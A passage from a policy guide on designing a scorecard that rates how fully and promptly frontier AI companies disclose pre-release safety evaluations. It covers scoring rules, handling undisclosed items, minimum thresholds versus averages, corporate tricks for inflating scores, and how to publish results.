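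The scorer should then publish two totals, one counting only what the public can check and one that also counts what the committee has confirmed in confidence. If the committee confirmed three more content answers for Firm B this way, B's content score would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and its equal-weight total from 0.62 to 0.68. Without the lower total, a company could move everything into closed briefings without losing points. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the same trade-off in outside reviews that stay entirely private. Developers may be more willing to host them, but nobody outside can judge their scope or quality.

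When nobody has disclosed the answer to an item, for example when neither the company nor the evaluator explains who could block publication, the scorer should count it as "no" and label it "not disclosed". The label avoids accusing the company of something the scorer has not established. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which combines safety and transparency indicators for ten AI models, estimated 13 of its 70 basic figures. It states this openly and gives its rankings little emphasis, mainly because they mix very different kinds of indicator. Estimates are a mistake in a measure of disclosure, because companies are more likely to keep quiet when the answer is unflattering, and filling the gap with an average would reward their silence.

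### Firms with no frontier release

A firm that released no frontier model during the year had no pre-release evaluation results to disclose. The scorer should record "no release" and leave the firm out of the ranking, because a zero would be unfair and repeating last year's score would imply a new assessment. If the committee asked the firm follow-up questions, the scorer should score only those answers. The firm may still use unreleased models internally, so the committee could have many questions for it.

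Leaving out items that do not apply can affect a ranking. Abraham and Bucknall gave OpenAI 23 points out of 37 and Cohere 22 out of 35, with the lower maximum because two questions did not apply to Cohere. OpenAI is first by points, but Cohere is slightly ahead by percentage, at 62.9% to 62.2%. Either method is valid, but the scorer has to choose one before seeing the results.

Companies should not decide whether their own models count as frontier releases, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The scorer can use the legal computing threshold if the amount of computing used to train the model is public, or the model's place in a public capability ranking on a set date. The Future of Life Institute relied partly on such a ranking to choose companies for its Index, but kept DeepSeek for one more edition when the company had no model in the top ten. Such an exception is defensible if the scorer announces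 it.

### Minimum requirements or averages

An average lets a strength offset a weakness. With equal weights, Firm B wins because its brief is early and easy to read, even though it answers only four of the ten content questions. A legislator might reasonably feel that such a brief is of little use if it leaves out most of the results.

The OECD suggests a geometric mean for builders who want to limit such offsets. The scorer multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so low scores pull the total down further. The three firms would then get 0.54, 0.57 and 0.40, which leaves their ranking unchanged. B still leads because A also has a low score, for its unreadable first page. A single zero makes the total zero, so a firm that published an excellent report 30 days late would score the same as a firm that published nothing.

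Minimum requirements are easier to explain. If the committee required at least 0.5 for both timing and content, only A would qualify, because B would fail on content and C on timing. But the choice of minimum matters as much as the choice of weights. Raising the minimum on every criterion from 0.3 to 0.4 would exclude all three instead of only C.

A sensible compromise is to set minimums only for what the committee cannot do without, and to rank the firms that meet them by average score. For most committees, the minimum would probably be results in at least half the risk areas by release day. A firm that falls short would be listed as "below minimum", with its five scores still visible. The committee should set few minimums, because companies have little reason to exceed a requirement.

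### Raising a score without informing anyone better

Once a score matters to a company, its staff will look for the easiest way to improve it, and one obvious way is to publish more. Giving credit for every detail encourages companies to publish everything they have, and a committee aide then has to find the important result in 300 pages. The scorecard therefore gives no points for the number of pages or tests. The company must supply a page reference for each content answer, and the answer counts as "no" if the rater cannot confirm it from that page and the next.

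| Trick | Score it would raise | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|
| Send an almost empty brief a month early and the real report after release | Timing | Score timing and content from the same document |
| Call a public launch "experimental" | Timing | Start the clock at the first outside user who is not a tester |
| Run many easy tests in one risk area | Content | Fix the five areas in advance and give no credit for extra tests |
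| Test one version and release another | Content | Require a fixed version name and a list of later changes; withdraw the "yes" if either is missing |
| Write the first page to match the readers' questions | Legibility | Change the wording of the questions each round and keep them private until afterwards |
| Hire an evaluator that depends on the company for most of its income | Independent checking | Require the evaluator to declare its ties, and count a dependent evaluator as "no" |
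| Answer every question promptly with a link | Follow-up | Require the company to quote the passage that contains the fact |
| Release a minor model with a model report and a major one with a poor report | All | Score every frontier release and publish the lowest total beside the average |

The scorer can assess evaluators' ties to AI companies using questions from the Future of Life Institute's latest company survey, which covers financial links, governance links and "material commercial dependency". The scorer still has to decide how much dependence is too much. An evaluator that receives a fixed fee for one job should pass, because otherwise hardly any paid evaluator would.

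Companies could also make outside testing difficult without refusing it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they studied had terms of service that restricted benchmarking, or banned competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside evaluation. A company with such terms could point to one friendly evaluator while keeping others away. The committee can use one of its five written questions to ask about such terms.

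Some of these rules have drawbacks. Keeping the reading questions private prevents a company from checking its legibility score in advance, and a strict rule on page references may penalise a clumsy but honest report. The committee should publish every indicator except the reading questions before the year begins, because a company that changes its report to earn a "yes" on attempts, thresholds or versions is doing what the committee wants. After each round, the committee should rewrite any indicator on which scores rose but aides and outside experts found the reports no more useful.

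### Publishing the results

Companies should see their draft scores and have a chance to correct them. The International Budget Partnership invited all 125 governments in its 2023 survey to comment, and 100 did. It published their comments in full and had an anonymous expert review each questionnaire. An AI scorecard could use the same process on a smaller scale, with about two weeks for comments. Scorers should recheck zeros before publication. When every company scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched archived pages and technical documents for a counterexample.

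The published table should put the five scores first and the total last, along with the range of ranks each firm gets under the different weights. Firm A's range, for example, would be "first or second". The International Budget Partnership also shows at a glance whether each budget document was public, was late or for internal use only, or did not exist. A similar display that marked each item as public, confirmed in confidence or not disclosed would be more informative to legislators than a decimal score.

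Small changes from year to year deserve little attention. *PH tops Southeast Asia in budget transparency* (2026), an Inquirer report on the 2025 round of the budget survey, notes that the Philippines rose from 75 to 76. Under the 2023 scoring method, a one-step improvement in three or four of the 109 answers could account for that rise. In the AI scorecard, a single content answer moves the equal-weight total by 0.02, so a firm could rise from 0.58 to 0.60 just by adding a version number.
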